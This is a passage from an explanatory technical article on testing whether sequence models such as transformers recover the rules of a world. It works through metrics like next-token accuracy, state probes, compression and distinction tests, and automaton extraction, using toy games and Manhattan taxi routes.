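# Measuring whether sequence models hold coherent world models

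## Worlds with known rules, and why legal predictions do not prove a model knows them

A sequence model is a program that takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. The large language models behind chatbots are sequence models whose symbols are words and pieces of words. Researchers have trained networks of the same design on chess games, taxi routes and protein sequences. Training is much the same in each case. The network receives many example sequences, but not the rules of chess or a map of the city, and an algorithm adjusts it until it gives high probability to the symbols that actually came next.

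Such a model may nevertheless continue a chess game legally almost every time. It may have learned the rules, or only patterns in the data that agree with the rules in ordinary cases. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a navigation tool to show why the difference matters. Engineers normally build one by mapping every street and then searching the map for a route. A model trained only on turn-by-turn directions would make the mapping unnecessary if it recovered the street network. If it did not, its directions could still be excellent on ordinary trips but fail when a road is closed.

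To find out which of the two has happened, researchers need a world whose rules they already know. They use board games, street maps and small logic puzzles, where a short program can check whether any sequence is legal.

### Tokens, states and automata

A *token* is one symbol of a sequence, such as a turn at an intersection, a move in a game or a piece of a word. A *prefix* is the sequence a model has received so far, and a *continuation* is a sequence that may follow it. After a prefix s, the model assigns probability m(a | s) to each token a, and these probabilities add up to one.

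The model predicts one token at a time, and multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a longer continuation. For example, the probability of ab after s is m(a | s) × m(b | sa). One way to judge a model is to measure how far its distribution over whole sequences is from the true distribution, as *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) does. Tests of world models are less demanding, since they mostly check which continuations the model treats as possible, not how often each should occur.

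The world is a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA). It has finitely many states, and in each state a token either leads to exactly one next state or is not allowed. A *state* is everything about the situation after a prefix that affects what may legally follow. In chess, the state includes the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether the king has moved, since a king that has moved may not castle. For a taxi with a fixed destination, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

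A DFA has five parts: a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of tokens, a start state, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that takes a state and a token and returns the next state. Vafa and colleagues add the convention that every illegal token leads to a single reject state with no way out, and that all other states are accepting. A sequence is then legal if it never enters the reject state. Below, L(q) is the set of all non-empty legal continuations from a state q.

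### A game with two columns

A small game illustrates these definitions. An upright frame has two columns, A and B, each with room for two discs. Players drop in one disc at a time, and each move is recorded as a token, A or B, for the column chosen. A move is legal if its column still has room, and the game ends when both columns are full.

The state is the pair of counts, first for A and then for B. Each count can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine states.

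| State | Prefixes that lead to it | Legal next tokens | Number of legal continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | the empty prefix | A, B | 18 |
| (1,0) | A | A, B | 8 |
| (0,1) | B | A, B | 8 |
| (1,1) | AB, BA | A, B | 4 |
| (2,0) | AA | B | 2 |
| (0,2) | BB | A | 2 |
| (2,1) | AAB, ABA, BAA | B | 1 |
| (1,2) | ABB, BAB, BBA | A | 1 |
| (2,2) | AABB and five others | none | 0 |

The prefixes AB and BA both reach the state (1,1), where the legal continuations are A, B, AB and BA. A model that follows the rules of this game must therefore treat the two prefixes alike. It must also treat the states (1,0) and (0,1) differently, although both allow either token next.

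### What "world model" means here

The phrase "world model" has several meanings in AI research. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the sense common in robotics and reinforcement learning, which is an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. Engineers often build that kind of model as a separate component, so its location in the system is known.

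*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) instead defines a world model by the network's internal activity. A network contains a world model if some simple function can compute a simplified state of the world from that activity, subject to further conditions that rule out trivial cases. Good performance is not enough to show that a network has one. A programmer could write a lookup table that returns the correct board for any sequence of tic-tac-toe moves, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see little use in saying that such a table has a model of the game.

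Vafa and colleagues define a model's *implicit world model* by its behaviour, as the states and rules implied by the continuations it accepts, and the tests described here follow them. By this definition, the tic-tac-toe table would pass if it had an entry for every sequence and its outputs were legal moves. A network's *internal representation* is what it encodes inside. This can differ from its implicit world model because, as *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) points out, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

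### The next-token test

Before 2024, researchers had two ways of checking for a world model, one for each of these senses. Earlier work on much smaller networks had used similar checks. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network to predict the next symbol in strings from a finite-state grammar, and found that it could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly. They then analysed the activity of its hidden layer and found that it held information about the whole path through the grammar.

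The modern form of the behavioural check comes from chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the network design that language models use, on up to 200,000 games. Their notation names a move by its starting and ending squares, so f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5, and each square is one token. A researcher can therefore test the model without any extra tools by giving it a game followed by the single token f1. The model's next prediction can be read as a prediction of where the piece on f1 can go.

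In the running example, after three moves by each side, White has a bishop on f1 with five legal destinations: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model misrepresents the type of piece on f1, because a bishop cannot move sideways. A prediction of g2 would suggest that the model does not represent the pawn on that square.

The team tried this on 1,000 prefixes of 51 to 100 moves, none of which had occurred in training. The model's most probable ending square was legal in 97.7% of cases, compared with 74.0% when it was trained on only 15,000 games. The team also measured what share of the model's R most probable squares were legal, where R is the number of legal destinations for the piece. The best-trained plain model scored only 85.6% on this measure. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this score to be lower than the first, because people choose sensible moves,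 and training on their games does little to make a model assign probability to legal moves that nobody would make.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they enclose. They trained one transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. After each prefix of games held back from training, they checked whether the move the model rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

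Memorising games cannot explain this. The team removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data by excluding every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. The retrained model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

This procedure, the *next-token test*, measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal. In Othello, only a few of the 60 available tokens are legal at any moment, so the untrained network scores poorly and a high score takes some learning. Other worlds forbid far fewer tokens, which makes the test easier.

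### The state probe

The second check uses a *state probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to identify the current state from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a prediction. Training the probe does not change the sequence model. If the probe can identify the state in cases it was not trained on, the activations contain the state in some form.

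For Othello, the probe had to label each tile as empty, black or white. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, and their error rate never fell below 20%. Probes with one additional layer reached an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer of the model trained on random games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later paper on the same model, argues that the model does represent the board linearly.

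Probe scores need a baseline. Labeling every tile "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, but a two-layer probe on an untrained Othello network gets this down to about 26%, because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves. The evidence for learning is therefore the further drop from 26% to 1.7% when the network is trained.

A probe also does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues tested this by altering the activations until the probe's output was a board with one tile changed, letting the network finish its computation, and comparing its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions shifted accordingly, which is good evidence that the representation plays a causal role in that model. However, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models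 and found that in most of them the board state that a linear probe extracts has no causal role in the next prediction.

### Recovery, and why exact prediction guarantees it

Neither check says what full success would be. Vafa and colleagues supply a definition. A model *recovers* a DFA if it accepts exactly the continuations that the true rules allow, after every legal prefix. If M(s) stands for the set of continuations to which the model gives positive probability after the prefix s, recovery means:

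M(s) = L(q) for every accepting state q and every prefix s that leads to q.

A model can miss this standard by accepting an illegal continuation or by rejecting a legal one. The next-token test detects only the first kind of error, and only when the model ranks an illegal token first. Suppose a model of the two-column game always plays A until column A is full and then plays B. Its choice is legal after every prefix, so it scores 100% on the next-token test. From the empty frame, however, it accepts only A, AA, AAB and AABB, which are four of the eighteen legal continuations. Such a model is *sound*, meaning that it never chooses an illegal continuation after a legal prefix, but it falls well short of recovery.

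A stricter condition on single tokens, *exact next-token prediction*, closes this gap. A model satisfies it if, after every legal prefix, the model gives positive probability to every legal token and to no others. In symbols, m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) is not the reject state, for every accepting state q and every prefix s that leads to q. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the DFA if and only if it satisfies this condition.

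If a model accepts exactly the continuations that the rules allow, it also accepts exactly the next tokens they allow, because a next token is a continuation of length one.

The other direction follows from applying the condition to each token of a continuation in turn. A legal prefix extended by legal tokens is still a legal prefix, so the condition applies again to the next token. The model therefore gives positive probability to every token of a legal continuation. In an illegal continuation, everything before the first illegal token is legal, so the condition applies there too, and the model gives that token probability zero. In the two-column game, for example, the continuation BAA after the prefix A is illegal. An exact model accepts B and the first A, which lead to (1,1) and then (2,1). The last A would be a third disc in column A, so the model gives it probability zero and rejects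 the continuation.

Real networks give every token a positive probability, so strictly speaking they accept every token. Researchers therefore choose an *acceptance threshold*, ε, and count a token as accepted only if its probability is above ε.

### Near-exact prediction is another matter

The equivalence result guarantees complete recovery only when next-token prediction is exact. Vafa and colleagues show with a simple example that a model's predictions can be 99% correct while its recovery is far from complete, so the result does not justify the next-token test for imperfect models.

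Even in the two-column game, a guesser that ignores the board and always gives A and B probability one half each makes mostly legal guesses. In four of the eight unfinished states, both columns have room, so any guess is legal. In the other four, one column is full, so half of all guesses are legal. Averaged over the eight states, 75% of its guesses are legal. The figure is 81% if players choose at random among the legal columns and the average is taken over the four moves of a game instead.

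The sequences that the guesser accepts from the empty frame look worse as they get longer.

| Length of continuation | Accepted by the guesser | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |

A complete game takes four moves, and only six of the guesser's sixteen four-move games are legal. The guesser also accepts games of five or more moves, which don't fit in the frame.

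Taller columns raise the guesser's score, even though it still ignores the board. With two columns of n discs each, its average score over unfinished states is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 75% when n is 2, 92% when n is 10 and 99% when n is 100.

Vafa and colleagues use a larger version, which they call *cumulative Connect-4*. In the original Connect-4, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. The cumulative version has seven columns that each hold n discs, and play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A token is a number from 1 to 7, and the state is the number of discs in each column. Their guesser gives each column probability 1/7 after any prefix.

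When n = 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it has room in all but one of these 1,001 cases. All seven columns therefore have room in (1000/1001)^7, or about 99.3%, of states, and in those states every guess is legal. In most of the remaining states only one column is full, so six guesses in seven are legal. Averaged over all states, a guess is legal about 99.9% of the time. Yet the chance that the guesser gets through a whole game of 7,000 moves without an illegal one is roughly one in a hundred billion.

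The guesser does not meet the definition of recovery, because its accepted continuations don't match the legal ones after any prefix. Every legal continuation ends when the grid is full, whereas the guesser accepts sequences of every length. Balogh and Jelasity call simple measures such as next-token accuracy misleading because a completely wrong model can score highly.

None of this contradicts the equivalence result, which requires exact prediction after *every* legal prefix, including those that end with a full column. A model of cumulative Connect-4 can be right about those prefixes only if it has in effect counted the discs all along. Nearly all the information about whether a model keeps count comes from the near-full boards, but an average over states gives them less than 1% of the weight.

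### States that differ only later

The example is artificial, but the weakness behind it is general, and a classic result from the theory of formal languages explains it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem that carries their names in the late 1950s. It starts from a way of comparing two prefixes. Call s₁ and s₂ equivalent if no continuation ever separates them:

for every sequence x, s₁x is legal if and only if s₂x is legal.

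In the two-column game, AB and BA are equivalent, but A and B are not, because AA is legal after B and illegal after A. Equivalence sorts all sequences into classes. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton, the *minimal* DFA, then has exactly one state per class. The two-column game has ten classes, one for each of the nine states and one for all the illegal sequences, which belong to the reject state.

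What matters for testing is a consequence. In a minimal DFA, any two different states have different sets of legal continuations:

if q₁ ≠ q₂, then L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂).

Some sequence is therefore legal from one state and illegal from the other, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this sequence is short. If it is a single token, comparing the legal next tokens is enough to tell the states apart. Otherwise both states allow the same next tokens, and confusing them will not cause a model to make a mistake on the next move.

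*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) defines two states as i-equivalent if no sequence of length i or less separates them. For the two-column game, sequences of length one sort the nine states into four groups: both tokens legal, only A, only B, and neither. The first group contains (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), which have 18, 8, 8 and 4 legal continuations. Sequences of length two then separate all nine states.

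In cumulative Connect-4 with columns of 1,000, the first round separates very few of the states. The legal next tokens depend only on which columns are full, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible sets of legal tokens for 1,001^7, or about 10^21, states. About 7.8 × 10^18 of these states have fewer than 500 discs in every column, and all of them accept any sequence of up to 500 tokens.

In this game, the length of the shortest separating sequence depends on the columns where the two boards have different numbers of discs. In each of these columns, the fuller board has some number of places left, and f is the smallest of these numbers. Both boards accept f more discs in the column with that minimum, but only one accepts another, so the shortest separating sequence has length f + 1. For an empty grid and a grid with a single disc, that length is 1,000 moves.

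Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that separates them has length 4, so they must differ in a column where the fuller board has three places left. Other separating sequences are much longer, up to 30 tokens, because a player can put discs elsewhere first. The paper also says that about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of length 29 are legal on both boards. This number cannot be right, because seven columns allow only 7^29 sequences of that length, legal or not, which is about 3.2 × 10^24. The true count is even smaller. If the longest separating sequence has 30 tokens, the two boards have 29 free places in common, and players can fill those places in at most about 3.9 × 10^20 different orders. The error does not affect the argument, which depends on the boards allowing the same sequences for three moves and differing at the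 fourth.

*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves a general limit on how far ahead a test has to look: if any sequence separates two states of a DFA with n states, then one of length n − 2 or less does. For the two-column game, which has ten states, this limit is 8, while the true maximum is 2. For the large grid, the limit is near 10^21, which is of no practical help because 1,000 tokens would always be enough. A usable test has to work from the rules of the particular world and compare the continuations a model accepts with the legal ones at the lengths where states begin to differ.

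## Scoring whether a model merges and separates histories correctly

In the two-column game, a model has to merge the prefixes AB and BA and keep A and B apart. Vafa and colleagues built one test for each ability. Both tests take two prefixes and look for the shortest continuations that the model accepts after one prefix but not the other. They then compare these with the continuations that the true rules allow from one state but not the other.

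### Interior and boundary

For two states q₁ and q₂, the *interior* is the set of continuations that are legal from both:

I(q₁, q₂) = L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂).

These continuations cannot tell the two states apart. The *boundary* contains the continuations that can, without any unnecessary tokens at the end. A continuation x = x₁x₂…xₖ belongs to the boundary ∂(q₁, q₂) if

x ∈ L(q₁), x ∉ L(q₂), and x₁…xⱼ ∈ I(q₁, q₂) for every j from 1 to k − 1.

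In words, x is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂, and the two states agree until its last token.

In the two-column game, the states after A and after B, (1,0) and (0,1), each have eight legal continuations. They share four of these, A, B, AB and BA, which form the interior. The other four from (1,0) are BB, ABB, BAB and BBA. BBA isn't in the boundary because its prefix BB already separates the states, so the boundary is {BB, ABB, BAB}.

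The boundary depends on the order of the states. From (0,1) to (1,0), it is {AA, ABA, BAA}. The boundary from (1,1) to (0,0) is empty, because every sequence that is legal from (1,1) is also legal from the empty frame, but the boundary from (0,0) to (1,1) is not. Of the 72 ordered pairs of different states in this game, 27 have an empty boundary. The boundary is never empty when both boards hold the same number of discs, since each board then has more room than the other in one of the columns.

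As before, M(s) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after the prefix s. Replacing L(q₁) and L(q₂) in the definition of the boundary with M(s₁) and M(s₂) gives the model's boundary, ∂ₘ(s₁, s₂). This boundary is defined for a pair of prefixes rather than a pair of states, because a faulty model may treat two prefixes differently even when they lead to the same state.

### Recall and precision

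Two fractions compare the boundaries. In the formulas, |X| is the number of members of the set X, and X \ Y means the members of X that are not in Y.

Boundary recall = |∂(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| ÷ |∂(q₁, q₂)|

Recall starts from the true boundary. It is the share of those continuations that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.

Boundary precision = |∂ₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| ÷ |∂ₘ(s₁, s₂)|

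Precision starts from the model's boundary. It is the share of those continuations that are really legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

Neither formula gives credit for the interior, so the guesser in cumulative Connect-4 has a boundary recall of 0 for every pair of different states, however tall the columns are.

### The compression test

The *compression test* checks whether a model merges prefixes that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues run it as follows.

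1. Choose a state at random.
2. Choose two different prefixes, s₁ and s₂, that both lead to this state. For taxi routes, pick a length at random and take two random walks of that length backwards from the intersection. For Othello, play 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reached.
3. Let the model generate 30 complete continuations after s₁, using only tokens whose probability is above the acceptance threshold ε. The main experiments set ε to 0.01.
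4. Give the model each of these continuations after s₂, and check whether the probability of every token is above ε there too.
5. Score the pair 1 if the model accepts all the continuations after s₂, and 0 if it rejects any of them.
6. Average the scores of the pairs that belong to each state, and then average over states.

The result is *compression precision*. Each pair scores either 0 or 1 because a state has no boundary with itself. With no true boundary, recall can't be measured, and any continuation in the model's boundary is a mistake that makes precision 0. If the model's boundary is empty, as it should be, the formula gives 0/0, and Vafa and colleagues define the score as 1.

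Later work does not always keep this rule. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for the share of continuations that the model accepts. A pair with one rejection in 30 scores 0 by the original definition and 0.97 by the new one, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The compression test uses the true rules only in step 2, when the tester picks the prefixes. After that, the test compares the model with itself, so a model can pass by making the same mistakes after both prefixes.

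### The distinction test

The *distinction test* checks whether a model separates prefixes that lead to different states, and here the true rules play a larger part.

1. Choose two different states, q₁ and q₂, and a prefix that leads to each. For Othello, both boards come from the same point in their games.
2. Using the true rules, go through all continuations of up to five tokens and keep those in the boundary ∂(q₁, q₂).
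3. Give each of them to the model after s₁ and after s₂. The share that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂ is the recall.
4. Let the model generate 30 continuations after s₁. Whenever the model rejects one of them after s₂, cut it off just after the first rejected token. The different sequences that result are a sample of the model's boundary.
5. Check these sequences against the true rules. The share that is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂ is the precision.
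6. Average both scores over prefixes and then over pairs of states. The taxi study used 1,000 pairs.

The five-token limit in step 2 suits a street map, where two intersections usually differ within a few turns. It would not suit cumulative Connect-4 with columns of 1,000, where only about 3% of random ordered pairs of boards have a boundary sequence that short. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues replaced the enumeration with 30 random legal games played to the end from each position.

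Distinction scores also depend on which pairs of states are sampled. Two taxi states can share an intersection and differ only in destination, in which case only the token that ends the trip separates them. With 4,580 intersections, a sample of 1,000 random pairs will usually contain no such pair, so the distinction scores for taxi models almost entirely measure how well the models tell intersections apart.

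### Why the tests rely on samples

Computing a large model's boundary exactly would require running the model on every continuation it might accept, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A typical intersection in the Manhattan data has two legal exits, so there are about 32 legal continuations of five turns and about 10¹⁵ of fifty.

Under the true rules, once two continuations have led to the same pair of states, a program can treat everything after them as one case. The tester cannot assume this shortcut works for a network, because the test is meant to find out whether the network treats different histories as one case.

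Compression can be scored without finding the whole boundary. A single continuation that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂ proves that the boundary is not empty, so the pair scores 0. Failing to find one does not prove that the boundary is empty. If the model would reject a fraction v of its own continuations after the other prefix, 30 independent samples miss the problem with probability (1 − v)³⁰, which is about 4% when v is 10% and 74% when v is 1%. Sampling can turn a true 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, so the measured score is an upper bound on the score that a complete search of the same pairs would give, and adding samples can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

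The test also checks each pair in only one direction. Suppose a model follows the rules of the two-column game perfectly, except that after BA it accepts B and not A. If the tester generates continuations after AB, about half of them begin with A, and the pair fails because the model rejects those after BA. If the tester starts from BA instead, the model generates only the continuation BA, which it also accepts after AB, so the pair passes. A pair can therefore fail the compression test even if the model makes only legal moves.

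Distinction precision has no such guarantee. It is the share of correct sequences in a sample of the model's boundary, and a sample can contain too many or too few of them.

A failed pair proves that the model is inconsistent in what it accepts at the chosen threshold, but the network may still encode the correct state. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from one taxi model's activations after both prefixes of every failed pair they inspected.

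### Three faulty models, scored by hand

The two-column game is small enough to do all this on paper. The compression pair below is AB and BA. The distinction pair is A and B, whose true boundary is {BB, ABB, BAB}. For simplicity, each model either accepts a token or gives it probability zero.

The uniform guesser ignores the board and accepts every continuation after any prefix. It therefore passes the compression test with AB and BA, as it would with any other pair. For the same reason, it finds none of the three true boundary sequences, so its recall is 0.

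The guesser's distinction precision is 0/0 because its boundary is empty. The rule from the compression test does not cover this case, since it gives a score of 1 only to a boundary that is *correctly* empty. A tester who applied it anyway would report perfect precision on both tests for a model that ignores the board. Scoring the case as 0 or leaving it out is more sensible, but the tester has to state which they chose.

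**The alternator** accepts either column at the start, then only B after an A and only A after a B. The games it generates are ABAB and BABA, both of which are legal.

After AB the alternator accepts only A as the next token, and after BA it accepts only B. After either prefix, it therefore rejects the first token of any continuation it generates after the other, so its compression score is 0. For the distinction pair, it accepts B after A and rejects B after B, so its boundary is {B}. But column B still has room in both states, so B does not separate them and precision is 0/1. Of the three true boundary sequences, the alternator rejects BB and ABB after the prefix A because they repeat a token. It accepts BAB after A and rejects it after B, so recall is 1/3.

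These faults cause no trouble until something interrupts the pattern. If another player forces the game to begin with AA, the alternator plays B, which is legal, and then A, which is illegal because column A is full.

Besides (1,1), two unfinished states have more than one prefix. The prefixes AAB, ABA and BAA all lead to (2,1). Only ABA and BAA end in the same token, so one of the three possible pairs passes and the state scores 1/3. The state (1,2) scores 1/3 for the same reason. The alternator's overall compression precision on unfinished states is the average of these two scores and the 0 for (1,1), which is 2/9.

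**The B-counter** tracks the number of discs in column B and ignores column A. It always accepts A, and it accepts B only if there have been fewer than two Bs. Prefixes that lead to the same state contain the same number of Bs, so it passes every compression pair.

After the prefix A, the B-counter still accepts two Bs, and after B only one. It accepts BB, ABB and BAB after A and rejects all three after B, so its recall is 3/3. Its own boundary contains every sequence that ends with a second B. Up to length four, there are six:

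BB, ABB, BAB, AABB, ABAB, BAAB.

The last three each contain two As, but column A has room for only one more, so they are illegal from both states and precision is 3/6. This figure depends on the tester's token limit. Only three moves remain in the game after A, and with a limit of three tokens, precision would be 3/3.

Swapping the prefixes reveals the fault at any limit. The true boundary from B to A is {AA, ABA, BAA}. The B-counter accepts all three after both prefixes, so recall falls from 1 to 0. Its recall is 1 for five of the ten ordered pairs of different states with equal numbers of discs, and 0 for the other five. A tester who always put the board with fewer Bs first would measure perfect recall.

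The table below adds the sound model from the previous section, which always plays A until column A is full and then plays B, and a model that follows the rules exactly.

| Model | Compression, AB and BA | Precision, A to B | Recall, A to B | Recall, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guesser | 1 | 0/0 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Alternator | 0 | 0/1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B-counter (up to length 4) | 1 | 3/6 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
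| A first, then B | 1 | 0/1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exact rules | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

### What each test misses

Compression alone would give full marks to the guesser, which merges all prefixes, including those it should keep apart. In these examples, the compression test is still needed to separate the alternator from the model that fills column A first. The two have identical distinction scores in the table, although the alternator uses only the last token and the other model never makes an illegal move.

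Trained networks can also do well on distinction and badly on compression, as the random-walk taxi model does. This can happen because one rejected continuation is enough to fail a compression pair, while the same error lowers a distinction pair's score by only a fraction, or not at all if the test doesn't count that continuation.

The model that fills column A first has zero precision from A to B, even though its choices depend only on the state and it needs an accurate count to make them. It accepts AB after A but not after B, because it finishes column A first. The test treats the model as if it had marked AB illegal after B. This follows from the definition of recovery, which a sound model need not meet. A low score can therefore come from a model that has the states wrong or from one that has them right but uses only some of the legal moves.

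Even perfect scores on both tests do not guarantee recovery. For example, if a third token, C, is added for a column that does not exist, a model could follow the rules exactly for A and B but also accept C at any point and anything after it. Because the model treats C the same way in every state, C never appears in its boundary, and compression, precision and recall are all 1. The boundary tests measure whether a model separates states correctly, so they miss a mistake it makes in every state. Checking single tokens against the rules finds the error.

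### Extracting a whole automaton instead

An older approach is to extract an automaton from the network and compare it with the true one. Much of this work uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of sequences from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether a particular sequence is in the set. An *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

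*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) describes the table in which L\* records the answers. Each row corresponds to a prefix, and each column to an "experiment", a continuation that may distinguish prefixes. L\* merges prefixes with identical rows into a single state.

L* starts with only the empty prefix and the empty experiment. If the teacher answers by the rules of the two-column game, it marks the empty game, A and B as legal, so their rows are identical. The first automaton L* proposes is therefore the uniform guesser, which has one state and accepts everything. The teacher returns a counterexample such as AAA, and L* extends the table. Once the experiments include AA and BB, part of the table looks like this, with 1 for a legal sequence and 0 for an illegal one.

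| Prefix | no continuation | A | B | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table merges AB with BA and separates A from B using BB, the same sequence that appears in the boundary. Mascherbauer and Aichernig gave a computer-checked proof that L* always finishes if a finite automaton can describe the set and the counterexamples are genuine. If the teacher also confirms only correct automata, the result is the minimal DFA.

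Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state vector. Membership queries are easy because the network can classify any sequence, but equivalence queries are harder. To answer them, the team divided the network's possible state vectors into a few regions, which gave a rough second automaton, and compared it with the one L* proposed. When the two automata disagreed on a sequence, the network's classification of that sequence determined whether to give it to L* as a counterexample or to split the regions further.

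The method found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But extraction did not produce a usable automaton for this network in 400 seconds. L* had built one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues report that when a network has not learned the intended rules, the automaton typically grows until time runs out.

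In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) found the same limit when they applied the method to small transformers. They often recovered exactly the right automaton from transformers that had learned a language well, but got large automata from those whose predictions broke down on longer sequences.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Angluin herself proposed random tests as a possible replacement for the equivalence query. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use such tests to study transformers on languages with nested brackets, without examining the models' internals. By their formula, the first query needs 369 random inputs if the tester accepts a 5% risk of ever approving an automaton that is wrong on more than 1%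 of inputs. Each later query needs about 69 more than the one before. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the tests, so an automaton that is wrong only on rare sequences can still pass. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) extends L* beyond yes-or-no answers, adapting it to language models that give a probability for each next symbol.

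Extracting an automaton does not require the true rules, and when it works, a researcher can inspect the result state by state. Comparing boundaries requires the rules and yields only scores, but it still works when a model is incoherent or the world is large. The Manhattan taxi world has 4,580² + 1 states, or about 21 million. L* would need at least one row per state to recover it, whereas Vafa and colleagues estimated distinction from 1,000 pairs.

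## A full run on Manhattan taxi routes

A street map is a much larger world than the two-column game, and a model of it has a practical use. Vafa and colleagues trained three sequence models on taxi directions in Manhattan and evaluated each with the next-token test, the state probe, and the compression and distinction tests. They then drew the street map that each model's routes implied, and forced the models off their routes to see whether they could still reach the destination.

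### The street graph

Vafa and colleagues started with a public record of taxi rides between January and March 2014. They used only the pickup and drop-off points, so the study doesn't include the routes drivers took. Removing duplicate rides and rides outside Manhattan left 3,358,737 of about 15 million. They then moved each pickup and drop-off point to the nearest intersection on a digital street map.

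That map is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Streets have a direction, so a two-way street counts as two. Each street has one of eight compass labels, such as N or NW. From any intersection, each label leads to at most one other intersection, as a DFA requires. Some real junctions allow a turn only to drivers who arrive from a particular side. The graph represents each of these junctions as two intersections, so that the legal turns depend only on where the taxi is.

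A sequence consists of a token for the origin, a token for the destination, the compass labels of the turns, and a token that ends the ride. A compass label is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction. The end token is legal only at the destination. Each pair of current intersection and destination is one accepting state, and a finished ride is one more, which gives the total of 4,580² + 1, or about 21 million.

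### Three ways of making routes

For the first training set, the researchers took each taxi ride and computed the shortest route between its start and end with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for graphs. After they removed duplicates, 2.9 million routes remained. Since each trip has one shortest route, the set covers about 14% of the 21 million possible trips.

Real drivers avoid traffic, so the second set of routes accounts for simulated traffic. To the length w of each street, the researchers added a random number drawn from a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal w. This doubles each length on average, but doubling every length would leave the shortest routes unchanged, so only the random variation matters. They made 50 versions of the map this way and computed the shortest routes on each, which gave about ten times as many routes as the first set.

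The third set uses random walks instead of the taxi rides. For each walk, the researchers picked a random intersection and a random length between 3 and 100, then followed a random street at each step. The destination token names the place where the walk ended. The routes average about 50 turns, but Beckmann and colleagues measured a median distance of only nine moves from start to destination.

All three sets exclude very long sequences, and no origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data. For each set, Vafa and colleagues considered two sizes of transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and analysed the one that predicted held-out routes better.

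| Model | Training sequences | Training tokens | Parameters | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million | until it overfitted (best version kept) |
| Noisy shortest-path | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| Random-walk | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 |

The shortest-path model differs from the other two in size as well as in data. The noisy shortest-path and random-walk models are the same size, but the noisy shortest-path model trained for longer, on 8.4 billion tokens (five passes over 1.7 billion) compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Longer training therefore can't explain the random-walk model's better scores, although its training data had three times as many different routes.

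### The scores

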